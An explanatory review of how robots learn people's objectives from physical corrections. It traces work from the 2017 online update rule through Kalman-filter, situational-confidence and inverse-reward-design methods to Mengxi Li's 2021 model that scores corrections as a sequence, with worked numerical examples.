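# Mengxi Li's work on physical corrections and its place in robot reward learning and value alignment

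## How a push became evidence about what a person wants, 2017

When a robot arm carries a coffee mug too high above a table, a person sitting beside it can push the arm down. Roboticists call this a physical correction, meaning a push, pull or twist by which a person changes what a robot is doing during a task. The push is also evidence of what the person wants, because people seldom bother to push a robot that is already doing it. Reward learning is the study of how machines can work out people's wishes from such evidence. In 2021, Mengxi Li and co-authors contributed a method for reading several corrections as one connected series. It builds on a 2017 model that treats each push as separate evidence.

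Most earlier controllers made no use of this evidence. The standard technique, impedance control, makes an arm behave like a spring and damper attached to its planned path. The arm gives way under a push, which keeps the person safe, and swings back when the person lets go. Losey and O'Malley (2017) point out in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the person can change the robot's actual trajectory (the series of positions it passes through during the task) but not the desired trajectory that the controller tracks. The arm therefore raises the mug again unless the person keeps pushing until the task is over.

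A robot plans its motion to score well on an objective that somebody programmed. If that objective is right, a push is a disturbance and the robot should return to its plan, which is why engineers built controllers this way. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) instead assumed that people usually push on purpose, because the robot is doing something wrong, and that a push is therefore a sign that the objective is wrong.

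### Rewards, features and behaviour

To learn from a push, a robot needs an objective it can adjust. A feature is a measurable aspect of a trajectory, such as how close a mug stays to the table or how upright it stays. Adding up each feature along a whole trajectory ξ gives a list of numbers, Φ(ξ). A second list, the reward weights θ, specifies how much each feature matters. The trajectory's reward, θ·Φ(ξ), is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. With weights of 0.2 for closeness to the table and 0.5 for an upright mug, a trajectory that scores 0.3 and 0.9 on those features has a reward of 0.06 + 0.45 = 0.51. The robot's planner searches for the trajectory with the highest reward. Doubling every weight doesn't change which trajectory that is, so only the proportions between the weights affect what the robot does.

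Planning computes behaviour from reward weights, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Ng and Russell posed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour. The answer is usually not unique, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count among the foundational difficulties that the field shares with the branch of economics that infers preferences from people's choices. Even so, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's reward function, even if it never recovers that function.

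Most of this work used complete demonstrations, which the robot studied afterward. A few methods learned from corrections, but only to improve the next attempt. Bajcsy and colleagues wanted the robot to fix the current attempt while it was still carrying the mug.

### The objective as a hidden state

In their formal set-up, the true weights θ are a part of the world's state that the person knows and the robot cannot observe. At each moment the robot applies a torque u_R at its joints, the person may add a torque u_H, and the arm moves under the sum of the two. The reward at that moment is

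θ·φ − λ‖u_H‖²

where φ holds the feature values at that moment. The second term charges for human effort, so that a robot cannot score well by leaving the person to do the work. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process: some of what matters is out of sight, and the agent has to infer it from observations. The pushes are the observations.

Value alignment is the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people actually value. Learning from a push is a small case of it, in which the machine is a robot arm and a few weights represent the person's values. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined the general problem as a game between a human and a robot, in which both receive the human's reward but only the human knows what it is. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, a longer journal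 version of the 2017 work, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) describe this game as the most general formulation of physical interaction between people and robots.

The game repairs two faults in plain inverse reinforcement learning as a method for alignment. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee could learn to seek coffee for itself; in the game, its goal is for the person to have coffee. The second, which is harder to fix, is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts efficiently, as though no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this is in general not the best way for the person to act. In one of their navigation examples, an expert went straight to the most rewarding spot, and the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. It learned more from a demonstration that visited both rewarding areas. The 2017 model keeps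 the hidden reward but assumes that the person pushes only to fix the robot's motion, without considering which push would teach the robot the most.

### From a push to new weights

The robot still needs a model of how people choose their pushes. Bajcsy and colleagues assumed a noisily rational person, who chooses better options with exponentially higher probability but does not always choose the best one:

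P(u_H | x, u_R; θ) ∝ exp(Q(x, u_R + u_H; θ))

Here x is the arm's position and velocity, and Q is the total reward that follows if the combined torque acts now and the robot behaves optimally afterwards. A push with a Q one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, and a push with a Q two units higher is about 7.4 times as likely, so small mistakes are common and large ones are rare. Economists use the same formula for consumer choice. A multiplier on Q would set how reliable the person is. At zero, the person would choose at random, and as the multiplier grew, their choices would approach perfection. The 2017 formula has no adjustable multiplier, so the robot cannot separately infer that a particular person is pushing carelessly.

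Solving this problem exactly takes far too long for an arm that has to respond while someone is holding it, so Bajcsy and colleagues simplified it. Their robot plans as if it will learn the true weights at the next instant, so it never moves just to gain information about them. It keeps a single best estimate of θ instead of a full probability distribution. It also plans a single trajectory, ξ_R, and tracks it with impedance control, so the arm still yields when someone pushes it.

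The largest simplification concerns the push itself. Working out Q for every candidate θ is expensive, so the robot converts the push into an intended trajectory, the one it takes the person to be asking for:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹u_H

In this formula, u_H is a list with one entry for each moment of the trajectory, all zero except the entry for the moment of the push. The number μ sets how far a given force bends the path, and the matrix A sets how the bend spreads to neighbouring points. The bending method comes from Losey and O'Malley, who had derived a shape that avoids jerky motion because natural human reaching does too. For example, suppose a path has five points with both ends fixed, and A penalises differences in displacement between neighbours. A push that lowers the middle point by 10 cm then lowers the points on either side of it by 5 cm. If A did not link neighbouring points, only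 the middle point would drop, leaving a kink that the person pushing probably did not want.

Now the robot can apply the noisily rational model to whole trajectories:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) = exp(θ·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²) / ∫ exp(θ·Φ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_R‖²) dξ

The top line favours intended trajectories that have a high reward and do not stray far from the current plan. The bottom line, the normaliser, makes the probabilities add up to one, and it runs over every trajectory that the person could have meant. No computer can evaluate it in time. Bajcsy and colleagues used Laplace's method, which replaces the exponent with a quadratic centred on ξ_R and so turns the integral into the area under a bell curve. After this step the formula becomes

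P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ≈ exp(θ·(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

The approximation replaces an integral over all possible trajectories with a comparison to just one, the trajectory the robot had already planned. That trajectory is the best one only under the robot's current weights, so the approximation is less reliable for weights far from them.

The independence assumption enters when there is more than one push. The robot needs the probability of all the corrections together, and Bajcsy and colleagues assumed that, given the person's objective and the robot's current plan, each correction is unrelated to the others. The joint probability is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum with one term per correction. They added a prior, a bell curve around the starting weights θ₀ whose width depends on a constant η. The best estimate is the θ that maximises

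Σ θ·(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2η)

The first part grows without limit as the weights grow, so the prior does real work here: without it there would be no finite answer. Setting the gradient to zero gives a rule that a robot can apply after every push:

θ_new = θ + η(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

The constant η now acts as a learning rate. A feature that is higher on the intended trajectory than on the planned one gains weight, and a feature that is lower loses weight. The robot then replans the rest of the task. It can forget the push, since the new weights hold everything the rule will ever use from it. That is convenient in real time, but it suits some people better than others. Someone who pushes the arm down and then twists it to level the cup has made one change in two movements, and the rule scores the movements separately. (Li's sequence model does away with this assumption.)

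The rule matches two existing learning methods, online maximum margin planning and coactive learning. Bajcsy and colleagues said their contribution was deriving it from a hidden objective. Losey and colleagues call the rule all-at-once learning because one push can change every weight.

An invented example shows why the name matters. Let the weights be 0.2 for closeness to the table and 0.5 for an upright cup. A person pushes the arm down and, because a heavy jointed arm is awkward to push, tips the cup slightly. The intended trajectory scores 0.4 higher on closeness and 0.1 lower on uprightness. With η = 0.5, the update is

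(0.2, 0.5) + 0.5 × (+0.4, −0.1) = (0.4, 0.45)

The robot has learned to stay nearer the table, as the person wished, but it has also wrongly learned to put less weight on avoiding tilt. One such error is minor, but a second identical push would change the weights to (0.6, 0.4), and the robot would then put staying close to the table above keeping the coffee in the cup. A later variant avoids this by updating only one feature at a time.

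Losey and colleagues tested in simulation how much the shortcuts worsen performance. They used a point robot on a plane with a single unknown weight, a problem small enough for a fuller solution that keeps a whole probability distribution. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, normalised regret (the reward lost compared with ideal behaviour) was 0.55 for the fuller solution and 0.62 for the fast rule. They judged this gap negligible next to the gap between either method and impedance control. The result is reassuring, but the problem was too small to show how the shortcuts would affect an arm with seven joints and many weights.

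Another simulation tested whether the robot needs to learn weights at all or could simply adopt the bent path as its new plan. The robot that learned weights avoided a laptop on its own after four corrections, while the robot that only bent its path needed more. Learned weights also carry over within a task, so a robot that has learned to stay close to one table will stay close to a second.

### The user study

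Bajcsy and colleagues then tested the rule on a real JACO2 robot arm with seven joints. Ten people from the Berkeley community took part, all with technical backgrounds. In the three tasks, the arm tilted a cup that should have stayed upright, carried one too high above the table, or carried one over a laptop. Each participant tried every task twice with the learning robot and twice with plain impedance control.

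Because the researchers could not observe what participants truly wanted, they assigned the objective themselves, showed participants the desired trajectory, and asked them to obtain it with as little pushing as possible. This let the researchers measure success exactly. It also removed a difficulty that any household robot would face, since people can be unsure what they want or change their minds halfway.

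The learning controller did clearly better on all of the objective measures. Participants used less force (F(1,116) = 86.29) and spent less time in contact with the arm (F(1,116) = 75.52), and the robot's motion came closer to the assigned objective (F(1,116) = 21.85), with p below 0.0001 each time. F measures the difference between the two controllers relative to the leftover variation between runs. The 116 is based on the 120 runs (ten participants, three tasks, two controllers and two attempts) rather than on the number of people. The effects are large enough that counting runs instead of people is unlikely to change the direction of the result, but ten engineers and scientists are a narrow sample of the people who might one day push a robot.

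On a seven-point survey, the average score for whether the robot understood what the participant wanted rose from 1.70 under impedance control to 5.10 under learning, and the score for collaboration rose from 1.80 to 4.80. Predictability did not improve. Participants rated how easy it was to anticipate the robot's response at 4.90 under impedance control and 4.70 under learning, a difference well within chance (p = 0.82). One participant remarked that after a hard enough push the robot "would seem to fall into another mode". That is a fair description of the method, since a push can change the weights and therefore the whole remaining plan, but nothing on the arm displays the weights.

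The study compared learning with not learning at all, so it could not show that this particular rule is the best way to learn. The robot's objective in each task had two features, velocity and the one that needed correcting, and Losey and colleagues later pointed out that a single learned weight was enough to capture each task. A clumsy push had no second weight to change by mistake, so the study also could not expose the accidental lesson in the cup example.

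Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledged that their method assumed the robot had been given the relevant features in advance. Real tasks involve many more features, and a push may give information about only some of them. The update can only change the weights of features the robot already has. In the laptop task, the robot could learn to go around the laptop because the researchers had already programmed it to measure its distance from the laptop.

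## Accidental corrections, missing features and flawed reward functions, 2017 to 2020

The 2017 rule learns from everything a push changes, including an accidental tilt of the cup. Bajcsy, Losey and their co-authors proposed a remedy in 2018, which Losey and colleagues later described in full. The remedy assumes that a person means to change only one feature with each push, and the robot has to work out which one.

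### Learning about one feature at a time

Suppose that only the weight on feature i is wrong. Correcting that weight would change the robot's best trajectory, and the feature values would shift in some direction J_i. A perfect push would shift them in the same direction. Real people push less exactly, so the researchers assumed that a shift is more likely the better it lines up with J_i:

P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i·ΔΦ|)

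Here ΔΦ means Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R), the difference in features between the intended and the planned trajectory. Finding J_i requires working out how the whole plan would respond to a new weight, which is too slow to do while someone is pushing the robot. The researchers therefore assumed that each weight mainly affects its own feature. This reduces the derivation to a rule of thumb, in which the robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most.

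In the cup example, closeness to the table changed most, so only its weight is updated. The weights for closeness and uprightness go from (0.2, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.5) instead of (0.4, 0.45). Uprightness still counts for less relative to closeness, since the planner's output depends only on the ratio of the weights, but this results from the correction the person intended rather than from the slip.

Losey and colleagues first tested the rule on a simulated person who wanted a cup carried closer to the table. When this person pushed perfectly, the robot behaved the same under the old and new rules. The researchers then made the pushes noisy, so that they tended to pull the cup toward the person's body. The noisy person had to correct the all-at-once robot during 5.24 timesteps on average, and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56. The all-at-once robot took longer to correct because the person had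 to undo what it had accidentally learned about how close to come to them.

Twelve people then corrected a real arm under both rules. In one task the arm carried a cup too high, so one weight was wrong. In the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle, so two weights were wrong. With two wrong weights, the one-at-a-time robot finished with weights closer to the assigned ones (p < 0.0001). With one wrong weight, the cup's angle was better than under the old rule, but its height above the table was worse (p < 0.001). Losey and colleagues do not establish why. One possible cause is that the rule discards the intended height correction when a clumsy push tilts the cup more than it lowers it.

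The new rule's clearest benefit was during learning, when it made fewer updates in the wrong direction for both the cup weight (F(1,81) = 44.91) and the table weight (F(1,81) = 22.02). Participants also reported less need to undo things. However, they did not push for less time or with less force, and the arm's actual motion was about as good under either rule. Participants knew which rule they were working with, which may have affected their ratings.

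One survey question was whether some corrections only repaired the effects of earlier ones. Such a repair makes sense only given the earlier push, so the question is an early sign that people's corrections depend on one another.

### Keeping track of what the robot is unsure about

Both rules keep a single best guess of the weights, with no record of how reliable it is. If a person pushes the arm away from a laptop and the push also moves the arm away from a nearby table, the robot learns to avoid both. Its weights don't show that it has good reason to avoid the laptop but very little reason to avoid the table.

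Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, addressed this with a Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The hidden quantity is θ, which the filter allows to drift a little because people are not perfectly consistent. The measurement is the list of feature values on the corrected trajectory. The update keeps its old form, but a matrix K, the Kalman gain, replaces the fixed learning rate η:

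θ_new = θ + K(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

K = (P + M)Hᵀ[H(P + M)Hᵀ + N]⁻¹

P is the robot's current uncertainty about the weights, M is the drift, N is the noise in people's corrections, and H measures how strongly the features of the best trajectory respond to a change in the weights. After each correction, the uncertainty becomes (I − KH)(P + M), where I is the identity matrix.

With a single weight, H and N equal to 1, and no drift, a starting P of 1 gives a gain of 0.5. The first correction reduces P to 0.5, so the next has a gain of only a third. If the robot already knows the weight well, with P at 0.01, the gain is about 0.01 and an accidental nudge hardly changes the weight. The filter thus protects weights that the robot has good evidence for, whereas the one-at-a-time rule protects whichever features the latest push changed least.

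The new uncertainty depends on the surroundings but not on what the person does, so a robot can compute in advance which situation it would learn most from. In Losey and O'Malley's set-up, corrections come between attempts at a task, and the robot can choose its starting point or the layout of a virtual scene. If it is unsure about the table, it picks a start near the table. If the laptop is far from its path, small corrections don't change the laptop feature, so the robot would learn nothing about that feature.

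When nobody is left to correct it, the robot can use the same uncertainty to be careful. It considers its best guess of the reward weights and variants one standard deviation away, then looks for the trajectory whose worst reward across all of these sets of weights is highest. That search is hard for a jointed arm, so Losey and O'Malley reversed its order. The robot finds the best trajectory for each set of weights, then follows the one whose reward is lowest. This can give a different result, because the robot plans for one pessimistic set of weights instead of hedging between all of them.

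The evidence for the filter comes only from simulated users. These users moved one point of the path at a time toward where they wanted it, which violated the filter's assumption of unbiased noise. The filter still learned faster across 48 environments than the Preference Perceptron, which has the same form as the 2017 rule. Choosing the environments helped most when the robot already knew one weight well and the other poorly.

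### When the robot lacks the feature

A Kalman filter can represent a robot's uncertainty about how much the table matters, but not the possibility that the person cares about something the robot doesn't measure. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes the robot's arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also changes the arm's distance from the table, so the robot wrongly learns to move closer to the table.

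Keeping a full probability distribution over θ does not solve this. The probabilities have to add up to one, so they only compare the objectives with each other and don't show whether any of them is good enough. Suppose two objectives start out equally likely, and a push has a probability of 0.001 under the first and 0.0001 under the second. Neither explains the push well, but Bayes' rule gives the first a probability of 91%.

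Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, made that question part of the inference. They put a multiplier β into the noisily rational model and let the robot estimate it. They wrote objectives as costs to minimise; in terms of rewards, the model is

P(u_H | ξ_R; θ, β) ∝ exp(β(θ·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖u_H‖²))

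Researchers had usually fixed β in advance as a measure of how careful people are. Bobu and colleagues call it situational confidence. If the estimated β is low for every θ, the person looks random under every objective the robot can represent, and the more likely explanation is that those objectives leave something out.

Estimating β and θ together is too slow during a push, so the robot estimates β first, from effort. It computes u*, the weakest push that would have produced the same change in the features it knows about, and compares it with the actual push:

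β = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of joint torques. A person who wants the arm nearer the table pushes more or less straight down, wasting little effort, so β is high. A person who pushes mostly sideways and lowers the arm only incidentally has used far more force than the lowering required. With k = 7 and λ = 1, a squared force of 10 where 9 would have done gives β = 3.5, while 10 where 2 would have done gives about 0.44.

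To interpret these numbers, the robot needs to know what values to expect. For calibration, the researchers asked 12 people to push an arm to correct a particular feature, while the arm only recorded the pushes. They then computed β both as if the robot knew that feature and as if it did not. β was significantly higher when the robot was assumed to know the feature (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct an unknown feature also noticeably changed the known ones, so the 2017 rule would have learned from those pushes.

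From this calibration the robot gets p, the probability that its features can explain the correction, and scales the update by it:

θ_new = θ + ηp(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

If p is 1, this is the 2017 rule, and if p is 0, the weights don't change. With p = 0.25, the push in the cup example moves the weights from (0.2, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.4875). In the full method, p also depends on how well the new weights fit the change, so the robot has to solve for both numerically. The researchers also estimated β separately for each feature, because people tend to change several by accident.

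In the user study, another 12 people corrected a robot that held a cup too high or at a tilt, and that either had the relevant feature or lacked it. When the robot lacked the feature, scaling the updates significantly lowered regret (p = 0.001), and across the study participants reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046). When the robot had the feature, the methods did not differ detectably (p = 0.9991). This suggests that scaling does little harm in that case, though a test for differences on 12 people can't prove that it does none. Participants didn't rate the robot as better at understanding or completing the task, as one would expect, since a robot without a feature for tilt cannot learn to hold a cup upright with either method.

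The drawback of this remedy is that a robot that dismisses a push it cannot explain continues with its plan, even though the push is good evidence that the plan is wrong. Bobu and colleagues suggest that in collaborative work the robot could stop and ask for clarification when β is low for every objective, but the user study tested only the version in which the robot learns less.

They also applied the idea to complete demonstrations, where the robot has time to estimate β and θ together. Twelve people guided an arm from a shelf to a table, and the robot had features for efficiency, the table and a laptop. When people avoided the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, it spread its belief evenly across the possible weights and estimated a low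 β, as intended.

The method failed from a different starting position. Some paths that avoided the person's body now happened to avoid the laptop too, and the robot inferred from them with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. This is worse than ordinary uncertainty because the robot's high confidence hides the error. The other participants' paths did not avoid the laptop, and the robot's confidence fell again when all twelve were combined. Varied evidence can therefore expose the error, but a single push from one person usually can't.

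The opposite error also occurred. The robot's table feature added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the optimal demonstration lowered the cup to table height immediately. People sensibly lowered the coffee cup gradually. The robot therefore modelled their demonstrations as careless and needed all twelve to identify the objective clearly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot cannot tell from low confidence alone whether it is missing a feature or has a wrong model of how people choose. They expect detection to get harder as robots represent richer sets of objectives, because some objective will then fit almost any single input.

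### A designer's reward function as evidence

The features and starting weights in all these experiments came from a designer, and designers make mistakes too. A proxy reward is a reward function written by a designer that only approximates what the designer wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat the proxy reward as evidence about the true reward, much as Bajcsy and colleagues treated a push.

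In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Her reward function works on test maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later meets lava, which she never considered. If it follows the reward function literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

The key assumption is that designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behaviour, by their true standards, in the environments they had in mind. Write θ̃ for the proxy's weights and Φ̃ for the average feature values of a robot that follows the proxy in the training environment. Then

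P(θ̃ | θ) ∝ exp(c θ·Φ̃)

where θ is the true weights and the constant c expresses how good the designer is at the job. It is the noisily rational model again, with reward functions in place of pushes. If no training map contains lava, the lava entry in Φ̃ is zero, and a true lava weight of −100 fits the proxy exactly as well as one of +100. The proxy therefore carries no information about lava, whatever number the designer happened to give it.

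To turn this likelihood into a belief about θ, the robot must divide by a sum over every proxy the designer could have written, and each term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated this in one of two ways. They either sampled a limited number of proxies or had the robot compute how it would behave in training under the proxy, treat that behaviour as c demonstrations from the designer, and apply ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot must also be given the set of possible proxies, which a follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), lists among the method's assumptions.

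The belief is of little use if the robot then maximises expected reward, because that is the same as planning with the average weights and ignoring the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew samples θ_i from it and chose the trajectory with the best worst case:

ξ* = argmax_ξ min_i θ_i·Φ(ξ)

Some of the sampled reward functions give lava a very low reward, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes around it. Losey and O'Malley based their careful planning on this. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole path, because no single sample then had to give a low reward to every kind of terrain. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If a designer shifts the features so that one option scores zero on all of them, that option has a reward of zero under every sample, and the robot will choose it unless the alternative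 has a positive reward under every sample. The researchers got the best results by setting the zero at the average feature values from training.

They tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In a second version modelling reward hacking, two sensors gave consistent readings of the terrain during training, but in the test one sensor's readings for lava resembled those for the target and the other's resembled those for grass. In both versions, the robot that reasoned about the proxy reward entered lava less often than one that optimized it literally.

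A harder version removed the lava feature and gave the robot 50 raw measurements of each cell. When the proxy was fitted directly to those measurements, the method still kept the robot out of lava, because lava produced readings unlike anything in training. When the proxy relied on a classifier that sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse. The classifier had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell as the target, which misled the robot that obeyed the proxy literally. The robot that reasoned about the proxy had to find a linear reward that matched its training behaviour and work out how uncertain that reward was. This was difficult because the behaviour now depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the raw measurements.

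The robot avoids whatever is unfamiliar, good or bad, so it would also steer around an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought that asking the designer follow-up questions would solve this. The method also needs a reward that is roughly linear in the robot's features, and it assumes that design errors follow a simple pattern. No human designers took part in the experiments, and in the simpler versions the researchers drew the proxy reward at random.

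A proxy reward covers every feature the designer thought of, but it is informative only about choices that arose in the environments the designer had in mind. A person pushes the robot where it is working, so a push can reveal a problem that no designer foresaw, such as a laptop in the way. Each push provides much less information than a proxy reward, roughly that one nearby trajectory would be better than the current plan. It also comes only after the robot has begun to do something wrong, which is tolerable when the robot is holding a mug too high but not when it is moving into lava. A designer can revise a whole reward function before releasing it, whereas a person correcting a moving arm may need several pushes to express one preference.

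## Mengxi Li's method for reading corrections as a sequence, 2021

A robot that scores each push separately can misunderstand a person who needs several pushes to express one preference. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* with two robot arms and a bag of groceries, and proposed scoring all the pushes together.

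Mengxi Li was then a doctoral student in electrical engineering at Stanford University, working with Dorsa Sadigh and Jeannette Bohg on robot manipulation, human-robot interaction and multi-agent systems. Li wrote the 2021 paper with Sadigh and Alper Canberk, both at Stanford, and Dylan Losey of Virginia Tech, who had helped develop the 2017 rule. Li finished the doctorate in 2023. According to the *People* page of Sadigh's laboratory, ILIAD, Li's next employer was Citadel Securities, a trading firm.

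The US National Science Foundation, the defence research agency DARPA and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, funded the work. The institute's share may have come from a $250,000 grant to Sadigh for modelling people's preferences, described in the institute's *Safe Learning and Verification of Human-AI Systems* (2023), but the paper's acknowledgements don't list a particular grant. The paper is about robotics and contains no argument about AI risk.

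### One person, two arms

Two robot arms are carrying a full grocery bag toward a wet patch on the right side of a table. A person wants the bag on the left, clear of some cabinets and a hat, and doesn't want the arms to squeeze or stretch it. Li and colleagues assume that the person can correct only one arm at a time, because it is hard to attend to both. Pushing one arm to the left changes the distance between the arms, so even the best first push deforms the bag. A second push, on the other arm, restores its shape.

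Under the independence assumption, the robot treats the first push as if it fully showed what the person wants. The person moved the bag left and deformed it, so the robot infers that the bag's shape matters little. The earlier remedies for accidental learning don't help. If the bag's shape changed more than its progress toward the goal, a robot that learns about one feature at a time would update only the weight on shape, in the wrong direction. Situational confidence is meant for robots that lack a feature, and this robot has every feature it needs.

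Another option is to wait until the person has finished and learn from the final trajectory. That is too late to help with the current task, and the final trajectory can be a poor guide to the objective when the person can't fix everything. The arms may keep the right distance from an obstacle in some stretches and hold the bag properly in others, without doing both throughout.

### Scoring the pushes together

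The robot starts with a plan that is best under its initial weights, ξ_R⁰ = argmax_ξ θ⁰·Φ(ξ). The first push bends this plan into an intended trajectory, as in 2017, but each later push bends the previous intended trajectory:

ξ_H^i = ξ_H^(i−1) + μA⁻¹a_H^i

Here a_H^i is the force of the i-th push. After K pushes the robot has K intended trajectories, and it scores them with a quantity that Li and colleagues call the accumulated evidence:

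D(ξ_H¹, …, ξ_H^K, θ) = Σ α^(K−t) R(ξ_H^t, θ) − λ Σ ‖a_H^t‖²

R(ξ, θ) is the trajectory's reward, and both sums run over the pushes from t = 1 to K. The constant α discounts older corrections. With three pushes and α = 0.5, the three rewards are weighted by 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The constant λ, which Li and colleagues write as γ, sets the penalty on effort.

The first sum includes the intermediate trajectories because people care about what happens on the way. Someone who wants the groceries intact won't crush the bag just to avoid an extra push. They may have to accept a brief squeeze, though, and D alone doesn't show whether the squeeze was unavoidable or the person didn't mind it. The robot also needs information about what else the person could have done.

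Li and colleagues therefore compare D with the highest value that any sequence of K pushes could have reached under the same objective, D*(θ). They again assume a noisily rational person and use Laplace's method, which gives

P(ξ_H¹, …, ξ_H^K | θ) ≈ exp(D(ξ_H¹, …, ξ_H^K, θ) − D*(θ))

If the person's pushes were the best possible for some θ, the exponent is zero and θ gets the highest likelihood. The further the pushes fall short of the best possible, the less likely θ is to be what the person wants. This formula gives each θ its own reference point, whereas the 2017 rule used the robot's current plan as the reference point for every θ.

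The method accounts for the links between corrections mainly through D*. D is a sum with one term per push, so exp(D) would split into separate factors, as it does under the independence assumption. D* does not split this way, because the best first push depends on what a second push can repair.

Effort also affects the inference only through D*. The effort the person actually spent is the same under every objective, so it cancels when the robot compares objectives. Losey and colleagues give the same reason for the effort penalty dropping out of the 2017 rule altogether. In Li's method, effort still matters because the search for D* weighs reward against effort. If the robot's original plan already satisfied some objective, the best sequence under that objective would involve hardly any pushing. A person who pushed hard would then fall well short of D*, and the robot would assign that objective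 a lower probability.

Finding D* is difficult because the robot has to make a discrete choice of when to push and a continuous choice of how hard and in which direction. Li and colleagues' algorithm runs for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, it draws a new random set of push times, uses gradient-based optimisation to find the best forces for those times, and keeps the result if it beats the best so far. The search needs only the initial plan, the candidate θ and the model's constants, so the robot can run it before the task and store the results. While the person is pushing, the robot only has to compute D, look up D*, update its probabilities and replan.

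This shortcut has two weaknesses. A random search can miss the best sequence, in which case D* is too low and the candidate looks more plausible than it should. The stored values are also calculated as if the robot's path only bends. In the full procedure the robot replans after each update, so a person may make a later push in response to a plan that the search didn't include.

The search treats timing as one of the person's choices, but the method does not use how long the person tolerated the robot's behaviour before stepping in as evidence. Wang (2026) later did so in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*.

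### A worked example

An invented example with two features, progress toward the goal and the shape of the bag, shows how much the choice of reference point can matter. The person cares about both features, so the true weights are θ* = (4, 4). The alternative, θ1 = (4, 0), gives the bag's shape no weight. Each set of weights starts with a probability of 50%, α is 1, and there is no penalty for effort.

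| What happens | Features | Reward under θ* | Reward under θ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pushes | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| The person pushes the first arm | (0.5, −1) | −2 | 2 |
| The person then moves the second arm to match | (1, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| The person instead drags the first arm further | (1.2, −2) | −3.2 | 4.8 |

The person pushes the first arm and then moves the second arm to match. Consider first a robot that judges each push separately, against the best single option available at that moment:

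- **First push.** Under θ* the best option was to do nothing, with a reward of 0, so the push gets exp(−2 − 0) ≈ 0.135. Under θ1 the push was itself the best option and gets exp(2 − 2) = 1.
- **Second push.** Under θ* matching the arms was the best option and gets exp(4 − 4) = 1. Under θ1 it would have been better to drag the first arm further, so the push gets exp(4 − 4.8) ≈ 0.449.

Multiplying the two gives 0.135 for θ* and 0.449 for θ1. The probability of θ* is 0.135/(0.135 + 0.449), or about 23%. The robot now infers that the person probably doesn't care about the bag, even though the person has just repaired it.

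The sequence model adds the rewards before making any comparison:

- **Under θ\*.** D = −2 + 4 = 2. No other pair of moves does better, since doing nothing twice scores 0 and dragging the first arm scores −5.2. D* is therefore also 2, and the likelihood is exp(0) = 1.
- **Under θ1.** D = 2 + 4 = 6, but dragging the first arm would have scored 2 + 4.8 = 6.8. The likelihood is exp(6 − 6.8) ≈ 0.449.

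The probability of θ* is now 1/(1 + 0.449), or about 69%. The second push counts as it did before, but the first no longer counts against θ* because the person had to squeeze the bag to get it to the goal undamaged. D alone would have favoured θ1, by 6 to 2.

Effort affects the probability of θ* even in this small example. If dragging the first arm takes 0.6 more effort than moving the second arm, the best sequence under θ1 is better than the actual one by only 0.2 instead of 0.8, and the probability of θ* falls to about 55%. If dragging the arm was hard work anyway, the person's decision not to do it is weaker evidence of concern for the bag.

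The example also shows a limit of the method. After only the first push, K is 1 and there is no sequence yet, so both robots give θ* a probability of only about 12%. The sequence model can reinterpret the squeeze once the second push arrives, but it doesn't predict a repair. A robot that replans immediately after the first push could therefore start handling the bag carelessly while the person is still reaching for the other arm.

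A robot that considered only the final outcome would also reach 69% here, since (1, 0) is the best final outcome under θ* and falls 0.8 short of the best under θ1. The sequence model can do better than that only in a task where the person can't correct everything by the end.

### The two experiments

Li and colleagues compared their method with two baselines. One multiplied the separate likelihoods of each push. The other compared the last intended trajectory with the robot's initial plan and ignored everything in between. All three methods used Bayes' rule to choose from the same short list of candidate reward weights.

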